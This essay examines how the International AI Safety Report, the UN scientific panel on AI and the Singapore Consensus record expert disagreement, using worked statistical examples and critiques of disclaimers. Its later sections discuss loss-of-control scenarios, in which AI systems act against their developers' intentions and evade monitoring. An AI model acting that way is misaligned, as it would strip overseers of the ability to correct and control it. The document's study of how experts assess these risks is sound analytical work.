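# How international AI assessments and research agendas record expert disagreement

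## The documents and what a record of disagreement must show

In an international AI assessment, appointed experts from many countries summarise for governments the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it may cause, and how people can limit that harm. In a related kind of document, the research priority list, experts name the research problems that most need work. Three series of such documents have appeared since 2024: the International AI Safety Report, the work of a United Nations scientific panel, and the Singapore Consensus. All three draw on dozens of experts, who disagree sometimes about details and sometimes about whether AI progress is about to slow down or speed up sharply.

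Expert disagreement is part of the evidence for an official who has to act on such a document, because a finding that nearly every specialist accepts deserves more trust than one that half of them doubt. Yet both can appear in the same confident prose. Courts and some scientific committees address this by publishing dissents. The AI documents mostly convey disagreement in less direct ways, and readers can learn much more from some of these ways than from others.

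### Three series of documents

The International AI Safety Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government (2025), the UK, as host of the summit, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report and also provides the secretariat. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had over 100. All three are written for policymakers and cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks.

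Those totals cover very different degrees of involvement. A team of over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. An Expert Advisory Panel commented on a draft, as did senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU as nominators of that panel. The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. A government's nominee can ask for a change, but the final decision rests with Bengio, who as Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

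The UN panel is newer and has a different legal basis. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people applied; the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel then had less than four months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first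 comprehensive report in 2027.

The UN panel as a body has the final say on its findings. The UN neither reviews nor approves them, and neither co-chair has the personal responsibility that Bengio has for the other report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which predates the resolution, proposed that an Advisory Council give final approval. The council would aim for consensus and, failing that, decide by a two-thirds majority. It could also amend the wording by the same majority. The Assembly did not set up such a council.

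The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities written for research funders and AI developers as much as for governments. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) built the first list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, around an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a second meeting in May 2026, which had more than 100 participants from 13 countries. A committee steers the work (eight people in 2025, fourteen in 2026), a few coordinators write the text, and the participants comment on it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the contributors in both years, whereas the same companies are listed as reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

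Neither year's account of the process names a final arbiter, but the stated purpose gives some basis for deciding what to include. The committees set out to gather points of broad consensus, so they have little reason to list a proposal that splits the participants. An assessment could report that split as a finding.

The three series also share people. Besides Bengio, who has a leading role in all of them, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang also advise that report and sat on the Singapore committees of 2025 and 2026. Stephen Casper is in the report's writing group and is a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore list. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2024 and 2025. So when two of the documents agree,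 some contributors are agreeing with their own earlier work. Adding the contributor lists together would overcount the experts who support a claim.

### Minority reports and their substitutes

A minority report is a separate signed text in which members who reject a finding state their own view and their reasons. For example, in 1980 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as BEIR III, published estimates of the cancer risk from low doses of ionising radiation and printed dissenting statements by two of its members in the same volume. Edward Radford, who chaired the committee, thought the estimates were too low, while Harald Rossi thought they were too high. They disagreed about the shape of the curve that relates dose to risk, which matters a great deal at low doses, where there is little direct data. Readers can see who dissented, in which direction and why, and that the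 committee's preferred estimate lay between the two dissents.

The AI documents list nothing like this in their tables of contents. The closest is a page headed "Differing views" near the end of Bengio's interim report, which contains two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the Expert Advisory Panel. He found the general tone too negative, and he asked that later versions cover the effects of AI on society and the role of human rights assessments. Seoighe does not dispute a particular finding or offer a rival estimate, so the notes are not a minority report, but they show that a document of this kind can include a named objection. The full editions of 2025 and 2026 list no such page.

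A device, in what follows, is any way of showing dissent inside a document that has no minority report. The AI documents use five:

- a general disclaimer, that is, a statement that contributors do not each endorse everything in the document;
- a passage saying that experts disagree, often with no more detail than "some" and "others";
- a range of estimates or a survey result, which may come from an elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts;
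- a position attributed to a named person, group or paper;
- a set of scenarios, meaning described possible futures, with or without probabilities.

### Breadth and depth

The breadth of a disagreement is how many of the relevant experts hold each view. Its depth is how far apart the views are and how basic the disputed premise is. The two vary independently, so "experts disagree" can describe very different cases. If a committee is split evenly over whether the best AI system will score 80% or 85% on some test next year, the disagreement is broad and shallow. If one member in forty holds that no existing test measures anything important, the disagreement is narrow and very deep.

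To show how widespread a disagreement is, a record must specify which group it covers, and the documents refer to two. In both the interim report and the 2025 edition, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", which describes 75 people in the first case and 96 in the second. Elsewhere in the interim report, Bengio describes the likelihood of several large risks as a matter of debate among researchers, a group that spans the whole field. Opinion may divide quite differently in the two groups. For example, the resolution on the UN panel asks for balance of geography, gender and discipline among the members. That may be a good way to compose a panel, but it does not produce a random sample of AI researchers. If 30 of the 40 members held some view, that would not establish how common the view is in the field.

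Depth has two parts because experts can arrive at the same number from different premises. The risks in the interim report include AI-assisted attacks and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio traces the different views on such risks to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit them, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. One expert might put a risk at 5% because she expects AI progress to stall, while another also says 5% because he expects strict regulation. If a regulator then loses its powers, only the second will revise his figure. A table of probabilities would not have shown this difference beforehand.

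### Uncertainty, definitions and values

Some statements that look like reports of disagreement describe something else, most commonly shared uncertainty. In the executive summary of his interim report, Bengio writes first that there is considerable uncertainty about the rate of future progress, and then that some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. Only the second statement shows disagreement, because the first could be true even if every expert held the same vague forecast. The phrase "no consensus", from the same report, could describe either two camps with firm and opposite views or a field in which nobody has formed a view. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. They don't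 attribute any of these outcomes to any expert in that sentence, so a reader cannot infer disagreement from it.

Disputes over definitions are a second case. The glossaries of both Singapore lists define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. The glossary of the interim safety report raises this to all or almost all cognitive tasks, and adds that the term has no universally agreed definition. Two forecasters with identical expectations about future AI systems could give dates for AGI that are years apart because one used "most" and the other "almost all". Asking both again with a single definition would show whether the gap closes. Song and colleagues found that their source authors used a variety of non-equivalent definitions, and stipulated their own without claiming that these were better. This keeps the list consistent, but the works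 it draws on still use the older definitions, so a forecast from one of them may answer a different question from the one a reader of the glossary has in mind.

Experts may also disagree over values. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early action may entrench measures that do not work, and delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. Two experts who agree on every probability may still differ over what to do because they disagree about which error is worse.

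In practice, a single dispute can involve several kinds of disagreement. The interim report discusses whether a general-purpose AI system can ever be completely fair. Some researchers cite mathematical results suggesting that, under reasonable assumptions, a system may be unable to satisfy every criterion of fairness at once. Others reply that a system can satisfy several criteria to a greater extent than systems typically do, and cite studies in which reducing disparities lowered accuracy only slightly. How much a given correction lowers accuracy is an empirical question that more studies will help answer. Which criterion should count as fairness is partly a matter of definition, and which to sacrifice when two of them conflict is a matter of values that no experiment will settle. The report accurately describes the question as "debated" but doesn't separate these kinds of disagreement.

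The documents deliberately leave out many value disputes. The two full editions of the safety report recommend no specific policies, the General Assembly asked its panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Singapore lists exclude policy research. Some value judgments still get in. Anyone who ranks research problems has to decide which harms matter more. Seoighe's complaint about tone was about the impression that accurate statements might leave on a policymaker.

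### Five questions

A complete record of a disagreement would let a reader answer these questions:

1. What are the views?
2. How many hold each?
3. How far apart are they?
4. Why do they differ?
5. What evidence would settle it?

An answer to the first question should use terms that the holders of a view would accept as their own, which is hard when their opponents do the drafting. The second question concerns the breadth of a disagreement. The third and fourth concern its depth, meaning the distance between the views and the premise behind the dispute. "None" is a legitimate answer to the fifth. If a dispute is over values, a government that funds research to resolve it will waste its money, and it is better off knowing that in advance.

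The documents themselves express similar aims. The UN panel's Preliminary Report describes the panel's mandate as documenting international scientific consensus and disagreements. This is the panel's wording, as the resolution calls only for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research and contains no instruction about members who disagree. In the foreword to the interim safety report, Bengio likewise wrote that "dissecting" the differences between experts would help policymakers and stimulate the research needed to resolve them, which amounts to a promise to answer the fourth and fifth questions.

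Even a minority report would not answer all five questions. It states a view, gives the reasons, and usually shows how far the dissenter stands from the majority, but it is a less reliable guide than it seems to how many members disagree. The signatures give only a minimum, because members who had doubts but preferred not to write a dissent are counted with the majority. A separate text by one member out of forty may also make the committee look divided to an outsider. The devices in the AI documents should be judged by the same questions, but it would be unfair to fault them for missing a standard that minority reports don't meet either.

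### Three panels with the same average

A summary figure can hide how much experts disagree. In each of three hypothetical panels, twenty experts estimate the probability of an event, and their mean estimate is 25%. In panel A, ten experts say 5% and ten say 45%. In panel B, eighteen say 25%, one says 5% and one says 45%. In panel C, all twenty say 25%.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
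| Mean | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Range | 5–45% | 5–45% | 25% only |
| Standard deviation between experts | 20 points | 6.3 points | 0 |
| Variance from uncertainty within experts | 0.1475 | 0.1835 | 0.1875 |
| Variance from disagreement | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The mean and the median are the same in all three panels. In panel A the median is the midpoint between the two camps, an estimate no member gave. The range is different for panel C but the same for A and B, although A is evenly split and B is nearly unanimous, with one outlier on each side. The standard deviation, which measures how far the estimates typically lie from their mean, is different for all three. In panel A every expert is 20 points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 20 points. In panel B only two are, so the variance is 2 × 0.2² / 20 = 0.004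 and the standard deviation is about 0.063, or 6.3 points.

The last three rows come from the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Pick one of the twenty experts at random and suppose that the event has the probability p which that expert gave. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the law takes this form:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

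The first term is the average uncertainty within a single expert's view. The second is the variance of the estimates across experts, and it measures their disagreement. In panel A, an expert who says 5% contributes 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the first term, and one who says 45% contributes 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The average is 0.1475. The second term is 0.2² = 0.04, which brings the total to 0.1875. In panel B, the first term is 0.1835 and the second is 0.004. In panel C, the first term makes up the whole total.

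The totals must be equal because they depend only on the experts' mean estimate, m. The first term equals m − E[p²] and the second equals E[p²] − m², so their sum is always m(1 − m), here 0.25 × 0.75. For a given mean, greater disagreement moves variance from the first term to the second, and a document that reports only the pooled figure of 25% doesn't show how the variance is divided between them.

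The division among experts does not matter for a single decision that depends only on the pooled probability, provided the reader is content to give every expert equal weight. A minister who acts whenever a risk exceeds 20% will act in all three cases. But if her advisers apply the same threshold to their own estimates, ten out of twenty will oppose the decision in panel A, one in panel B and none in panel C. The value of waiting also differs. In panel A, research that showed which camp was right would move the probability to 5% or 45%, and the 0.04 is the average amount by which the variance would fall. In panel C there are no opposing camps, so only new evidence about the event itself would help.

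The standard deviation also has limits. Suppose sixteen experts on a fourth panel say 15% and four say 65%. The mean, the standard deviation and the disagreement part are the same as in panel A (25%, 20 points and 0.04), but here a large majority disagrees with a small and much more worried minority. Readers can see this only if the report gives the number of experts at each estimate. No statistic computed from the estimates can show the premises behind them. The twenty members of panel C may have arrived at 25% by incompatible arguments, and if so, their estimates will diverge once evidence appears that bears on some of those arguments and not on the others.

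## Rules on differing views and general disclaimers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has detailed written rules for what to do when its members fail to agree. People have often compared the UN panel on AI to the IPCC, as United Nations University (2025) points out. But the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report rely on general disclaimers instead of such rules.

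### The climate panel's rules

The IPCC's members are countries, and their representatives decide on its reports in session. Paragraph 10 of the IPCC's governing principles (2013) requires them to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they judge consensus impossible, they must explain the differing views on the report and, if someone asks, record them. Differences over scientific, technical or socio-economic matters go into the document concerned, and differences over policy or procedure go into the report of the meeting. For example, a government's objection that a chapter overstates the evidence for some effect should appear in the assessment itself, while an objection that the IPCC should never have commissioned the chapter should appear in the report of the meeting. Both rules about where differences go apply only "as appropriate in the context", which leaves some room for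 evasion.

Paragraph 10 deals with governments, but Appendix A to the same principles (IPCC, 2013) also gives duties to the scientists. From the first draft onwards, a chapter's lead authors should identify disparate views that have significant scientific or technical support, and the relevant arguments. They must also record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. Once the IPCC has accepted a report, it publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so an outsider can trace an objection that is not reflected in the final text.

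If authors and reviewers agree that a published IPCC report contains an error but cannot agree on the correction, the IPCC's Chair can sign a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that the matter will stay open until a later assessment. Nobody may use this procedure merely to record a difference of opinion with the authors.

A chapter written under these rules should give a reader the competing views and the arguments for them, but it gives less information about how widely each view is held. Authors must use a calibrated vocabulary that reflects the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the published literature. The rules don't require them to count how many of the chapter's authors hold each view or to name the evidence that would settle a dispute.

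The lead authors also have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a rival view has "significant" support and whether it is "valid", and in most cases they will hold the consensus view themselves. The review editors are only a limited check on this, since the lead authors keep responsibility for the final text.

### Who writes the UN panel's rules

The General Assembly gave its AI panel no comparable instructions. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this is because governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare reports and how the body makes decisions. The UN panel has no such plenary, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves.

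This resulted partly from the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while countries in the global North opposed any channel for political influence. The outcome protects the members from governments but also means no outside body can require them to publish a dissent.

Four months before the Assembly adopted the resolution, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a proposal from Oxford, suggested a formal way to record objections. Any of the 40 member states on the proposed Advisory Council would have been able to add a footnote of dissent to the annual report. Two further councils, for industry and for civil society, could also have added footnotes, but only by unanimous decision. The experts drafting the report could not have added any. They would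 have worked by consensus and followed a norm of including all credible positions on an issue, which Morse and colleagues thought would make it easier to agree on a single report and give readers some information about the underlying uncertainty.

A government's footnote shows exactly who objects and to what, but it is weak evidence of scientific doubt because a government may object to a finding that its own scientists accept. The norm on credible positions was the more valuable part of the proposal for readers interested in expert disagreement. The UN panel could still adopt this norm, which does not require an Advisory Council.

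The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before publication. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the European Union's delegate asked how the panel adjudicates genuine scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them. The UK's delegate asked how the panel deals with disagreements and whether it would publish its methodology.

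Ressa replied that any member could challenge wording, add evidence, or register that they could not support a formulation, and said "that dissent stays visible". She did not say who could see it. Other panel members certainly could have, since Bengio described seven working groups that opened their drafts and meetings to the whole panel, a weekly plenary, and a small editorial group of volunteers whose meetings any member could join. Readers of the published report, however, get only the disclaimer.

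### What the disclaimers commit people to

In its disclaimer, the UN panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".

"Broad" is harder to interpret. It could mean that most members accept any given finding, or that any given member accepts most of the findings. The panel gives no figure for either. The disclaimer that members were not expected to accept every sentence also doesn't establish that anyone disagreed, since it would still be true if all 40 members had accepted every sentence.

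Under the International AI Safety Report's disclaimer, the text need not represent the views of Bengio, its Chair, or of any other contributor, though Bengio remains responsible for it. This is defensible for a synthesis, because a person can summarise a literature accurately without sharing its conclusions. But it also means that a long contributor list does not show wide support for any particular claim. The contributors to the first two versions did at least acknowledge continuing disagreement, which the UN panel's disclaimer does not.

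The IPCC, by contrast, has different levels of endorsement. "Approval" means that governments have discussed and agreed a summary line by line, whereas "acceptance" of the longer underlying report means only that they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover of an accepted report must state that governments have not approved it in detail. The UN panel applies the same wording to its whole document, so readers cannot tell whether its members reviewed the executive summary more closely than the rest.

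### Two hundred rejections

A simple example shows how much a general disclaimer can hide. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, and each of the 40 members of a panel rejects five of them. That makes 200 rejections in all. They could fall evenly across the report or pile up on a few claims:

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated on 10 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims each member accepts | 95 | 95 |
| Claims that someone rejects | 100 | 10 |
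| Members who reject each of those claims | 2 | 20 |
| Claims that everyone accepts | 0 | 90 |

In both cases, every member accepts 95% of the report and can honestly affirm broad agreement with it. In the even case, each claim has the support of 38 of the 40 members, so an official could rely on any claim with about equal confidence. In the concentrated case, 90 claims are unanimous and half the panel rejects each of the other ten. If those ten include the report's main conclusions about, say, the pace of AI progress, the official has a serious problem and no way to notice it.

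The concentrated case can arise in different ways. Each member might reject their own mix of the ten claims, with no pattern. Or there might be two camps of 20, one rejecting claims 1 to 5 and the other rejecting claims 6 to 10. The numbers in the table are the same either way, but with two camps, each has got five claims into the report that the other thinks are false. A reader would take the report for a shared position, although it is closer to a trade between the camps.

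If the panel published the level of support that a claim needs for inclusion, readers could narrow down how the 200 rejections are distributed. With a threshold of two-thirds of the panel, or 27 members, no claim could have more than 13 rejections, so the rejections would be spread over at least 16 claims. With a threshold of 90%, or 36 members, no claim could have more than four, so at least 50 claims would be disputed. Readers would then know the minimum support for every claim, but they would still need the count for each claim to find out which ones are weak.

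Even full counts would miss the findings that the panel left out, because a member who argued unsuccessfully for including a claim has nothing to reject. Ressa told the Assembly that consensus "has a cost", because 40 scientists who must agree will move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She concluded that governments would be receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her conclusion would be right if every member were at least as worried as the text implies. But it is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer that allows members to reject parts of the text, since some may have found those parts too alarming.

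### The charge that the panel smoothed over disagreement

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish* for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements. They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it makes contested understandings visible. They also object that the panel does not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether frontier AI and catastrophic risk are prominent because of a considered judgement of their importance or merely because of who sits on the panel.

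In 2023 and 2024, Dignum belonged to the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating a scientific panel. The publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, and the Omidyar Network Fund is one of the panel's donors. The article discloses both links. Neither gives an obvious motive for criticising the panel, and a reader might have expected them to make the article more sympathetic.

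The criticism contains two errors. Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", but the panel wrote that no member is *expected* to. The misquotation implies that each of the 40 members rejects at least one point, while the actual wording allows for no rejections at all. The mandate to document disagreements is also in the panel's own words, not the Assembly's, so the panel may have fallen short of its stated purpose, but it has not breached an instruction from governments.

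The central complaint still holds after both corrections. According to Ressa, members did disagree and had a way to register their disagreement. She also told the Assembly that they reached consensus easily on the overwhelming majority of issues, at least across national lines. If so, listing the few exceptions would have shown how strong the consensus was on everything else.

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals, three of which the panel could carry out by itself:

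- publish a method for reaching conclusions, including how the panel treats minority positions and what threshold counts as consensus;
- publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and responses to expert feedback;
- where there is no consensus, present the competing scientific views with the basis for each, in calibrated language that conveys the strength of the evidence.

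The other two, on money and conflicts of interest, need action from member states and the UN Secretariat. They include a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

The proposed threshold would rule out the most lopsided cases in the example above, but readers would still not know which claims were disputed. Records of deliberation might identify them, but members who know that outsiders will read the minutes may speak less freely or settle their differences before the meeting. Presenting the competing views is the most direct remedy but takes the most work.

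The panel's obvious defence is lack of time. Its members had less than four months between their first meeting and publication, and many had never worked together. Bengio told the Assembly that the first report could not be comprehensive, and that the panel intends to refine its processes before the first annual report in 2027. It would be unreasonable to expect a new body to produce IPCC-style annexes on that schedule, and a structured survey of the members' views on every finding would also have taken time.

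This defence doesn't cover everything, though. If the panel has a threshold for consensus, it could have stated it in a sentence, and if it has none, readers should know that too. If members registered objections to particular wording, as Ressa described, somebody already had a list of disputed claims or could have compiled one from the drafts. The report's preliminary status is a good reason to judge the panel leniently this year, but it will be a weaker excuse in 2027, particularly because two delegations asked about disagreement before the first report appeared.

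### One voice or several

Behind the dispute lies an older question about expert advice, namely whether a committee should speak with one voice. The case that it should runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials have little time and need advice that they can act on.
2. They are worse than the experts at judging a technical dispute between experts.
3. Opponents of a finding will use any published dissent to discredit it or to delay action.
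4. A panel should therefore resolve its disputes internally and publish what its members can jointly support.

The view that scientific advice should be directly applicable to decisions has wide support. United Nations University, for example, recommends this for scientific consensus bodies, provided they keep their independence. But officials can also act on advice that includes a dissent. A statement such as "Thirty-eight of forty members accept this" is no harder to use than an unqualified claim, and it is much more informative than a claim with a general disclaimer.

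The second premise is plausible when experts disagree about how to interpret an experiment. It is much less plausible when they disagree about values, as they may over the evidence dilemma, which the UN panel also describes. In such cases, an official needs the experts' probability estimates but has no reason to defer to their preferences.

The fear of exploitation is better founded. Critics of the IPCC have attacked its consensus to weaken its authority. But a general disclaimer can be exploited in the same way. Because it doesn't identify the disputed claims, anyone who dislikes a finding can point out that the panel's own members need not endorse it. In the concentrated case above, this casts doubt on 90 claims that nobody rejected. A panel that marked the ten disputed claims would expose those ten to attack and protect the rest.

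Ressa also made a political argument for unity, telling the Assembly that if 40 people from different countries and disciplines could find common ground, governments could too. The panel's agreement may well persuade diplomats of this, but the hope of persuading them gives the panel a reason to keep quiet about its disagreements. Readers who know this will trust the agreement less.

On some questions, the evidence supports more than one position. Which one an official should act on then depends partly on the consequences of being wrong in each direction, which are the official's job to weigh. If a panel publishes only one position, or a compromise, it makes part of that decision for the official without saying so. The panel should therefore give plural advice, setting out each credible position with its premises so that the official can see what acting on it would assume. This also helps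 if the majority turns out to be wrong, because the minority's reasoning is already on record and others can check it against new evidence.

One weakness of this argument is that somebody has to decide which positions are "credible". In practice that will be the panel, so the majority's judgement still influences the report by determining which positions are included. A panel that is too generous would give one member with an eccentric view as much space as the other 39. Reporting how many members hold each position reduces this problem, because readers can see that a view held by one member in forty isn't half of a debate. A government can still pick whichever position suits a decision it has already made, but the numbers make that choice easier to challenge, since the government then has to explain why it followed the one member.

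The two arguments conflict only over claims that split the panel, since both lead to the same text when everyone accepts a claim. Even on disputed claims, a compromise is possible. The IPCC's governments agree on a short summary line by line, while the underlying chapters present the rival views. The remaining dispute is mostly about how readers behave. The case for speaking with one voice is strong if published dissent leads officials to ignore sound findings, and weak if it leads them to use the findings more carefully. Neither Ressa nor Tucker and colleagues offer evidence on which happens. The UN panel plans to publish thematic briefs before its 2027 report, and it could gather some evidence by marking the disputed claims in one brief and asking delegations how they used it.

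## Passages that say experts disagree

A passage that says experts disagree, unlike a general disclaimer, identifies what they disagree about and usually describes at least two views. The typical form is "some experts think X, while others think Y".

### What "some" and "others" assert

Taken literally, a sentence saying that some experts hold X and others hold Y means only that at least two experts hold each view. In a field of 1,000 experts, it is true if two hold X and 998 hold Y, if the numbers are reversed, or at any split in between. It can be true even if 900 of them have no opinion. Readers may still infer that the two camps are similar in size because the two clauses are similar in length.

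"Many" has no threshold either. A hundred experts out of 1,000 may count as many if the writer had expected five. In a note added to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio writes that OpenAI's o3 model achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test, which "many experts, including myself" had thought out of reach until recently. Bengio names only himself and doesn't say how many others held this view.

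"Most" means more than half, but it is often unclear which group is being counted. Suppose 400 experts out of 1,000 hold X, 300 hold Y and 300 have no view. "Most experts hold X" is false of the whole group (40%) but true of those with a view (57%). In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that most experts expect AI to continue to improve. The claim is very probably right, but they cite no survey there, so readers have to take "most" on trust. The contributors have also become vaguer about their own disagreements. In 2024 and 2025 they said they disagreed on questions "minor and major", and in 2026 they said they "differ on some points".

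Reports of disagreement are easy to confuse with reports of mixed evidence, as well as with the statements of shared uncertainty discussed earlier. The 2026 edition contains examples of all three:

| Statement | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | People's judgements | Economists expect different effects of AI on jobs |
| The evidence is mixed | The results of studies | Writers' monthly earnings on one freelance platform fell by 5.2% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24% |
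| It is uncertain | How much anyone knows | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cyberattacks |

Experts can agree even when the evidence is mixed. Every economist could accept both freelance findings, because they concern different kinds of work. Experts can also disagree when no studies conflict, for instance when they have hardly any studies to draw on and must rely on general assumptions.

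Sometimes the two views in a "some and others" sentence don't conflict. A simple check is whether one person could hold both.

### Loss of control in three editions

In the 2024 interim report, Bengio writes that researchers debate the likelihood of several large risks, including loss of control, labour market effects, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Because he groups these risks together, readers cannot tell whether the researchers who doubt one also doubt the others. The interim report had about three pages on loss of control. The 2025 edition had about ten, and in them Bengio writes that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly.

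The 2026 edition repeats that judgement. At the start of its section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. Two experts could hold these views while agreeing on the probability and disagreeing only over values. If both put it at 1%, one might call loss of control implausible because 1% is small, while the other might say it merits attention because a 1% chance of human extinction is intolerable.

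The main text of the section contrasts experts who believe that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible with experts who think them implausible. This is a disagreement about likelihood, but "plausible" could mean anything from 1% to near certainty. Some experts in the first group may therefore be further apart in their estimates than some of them are from the sceptics.

Bengio and colleagues say more about why experts disagree. They attribute two arguments to the sceptics: that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. They also list three conditions for loss of control: a system has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The table below shows the probability that each of three hypothetical experts assigns to each condition,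 assuming that the conditions above it hold. Multiplying an expert's three probabilities gives that expert's probability of loss of control.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems acquire the capabilities | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| They have a harmful propensity | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deployment and monitoring leave an opportunity | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 0.45% | 22.5% |
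| Loss of control if the capabilities are certain | 25% | 0.5% | 25% |

A and B both find loss of control implausible, so a writer summarising these views would group them together, but different evidence would change their minds. If new AI systems clearly had the capabilities, A's estimate would rise to 25%, the same as C's, while B's would hardly change. B would change his mind only if monitoring failed. An official who knows the sceptics' reasons can therefore anticipate which news should change the sceptics' advice.

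The interim report attributed the disagreement over loss of control to society's precautions and the speed of AI progress. The 2026 edition attributes it to future capabilities, "behavioural propensities" and deployment. Propensities are the new element, and researchers can test them by measuring how often AI systems act against their developers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues say only two things about what would settle the dispute: there is too little detailed threat modelling, and existing evidence cannot show how current behaviour would scale. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

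The executive summary of the 2026 edition omits the disagreement about loss of control. It defines the term, states that current systems lack the capabilities, and warns that they are improving in relevant areas. A few lines later, its account of the future of jobs begins with "Economists disagree". An official who reads only the summary would conclude that experts are divided about employment but have no comparable dispute about loss of control. The summary has become less informative on this point since 2024, although the main text has become more detailed.

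### The UN panel on the same risk

In section 2.6 of the United Nations report, the panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as systems gain agency, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The paragraph cites no source and does not mention any expert who finds such scenarios implausible. The panel comes closest to reporting a difference of opinion two paragraphs later, on another question, when it writes that "some forecasters" expect AI-written code to speed up AI progress.

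All 40 members might have agreed to the sentence on one of two charitable readings. "Grows significantly" describes the direction of the risk rather than its level, so a sceptic who thinks the risk has risen from one in a million to one in 100,000 can accept it. The sentence also has a wider scope than the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, which is concerned with cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Losing control of "one or more AI agents" could include a company being unable to stop an agent for an afternoon.

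Officials are unlikely to read it that way, especially since the section ends with a warning about systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Even if the members were unanimous, a report meant to document disagreement in the wider field should still include it. Lack of time does not explain the omission either. It would have been enough to include one sentence from the description of the sceptics' view that Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, had published five months earlier.

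### Jobs and wages

According to the executive summary of the 2026 edition, some economists expect new jobs to offset job losses, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. In the section on labour markets, Bengio and colleagues present the second view as conditional, with wages and employment falling significantly if AI surpasses human performance across nearly all tasks.

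With that condition, the two views are compatible. An economist can predict modest effects because she doubts that AI will outperform people at nearly everything, and still agree that wages would fall if it did. Bengio and colleagues cite the same work for both the claim that wages would fall if AI became that capable and the claim that effects would be muted if it stayed narrow, so that work does not fit neatly into either camp.

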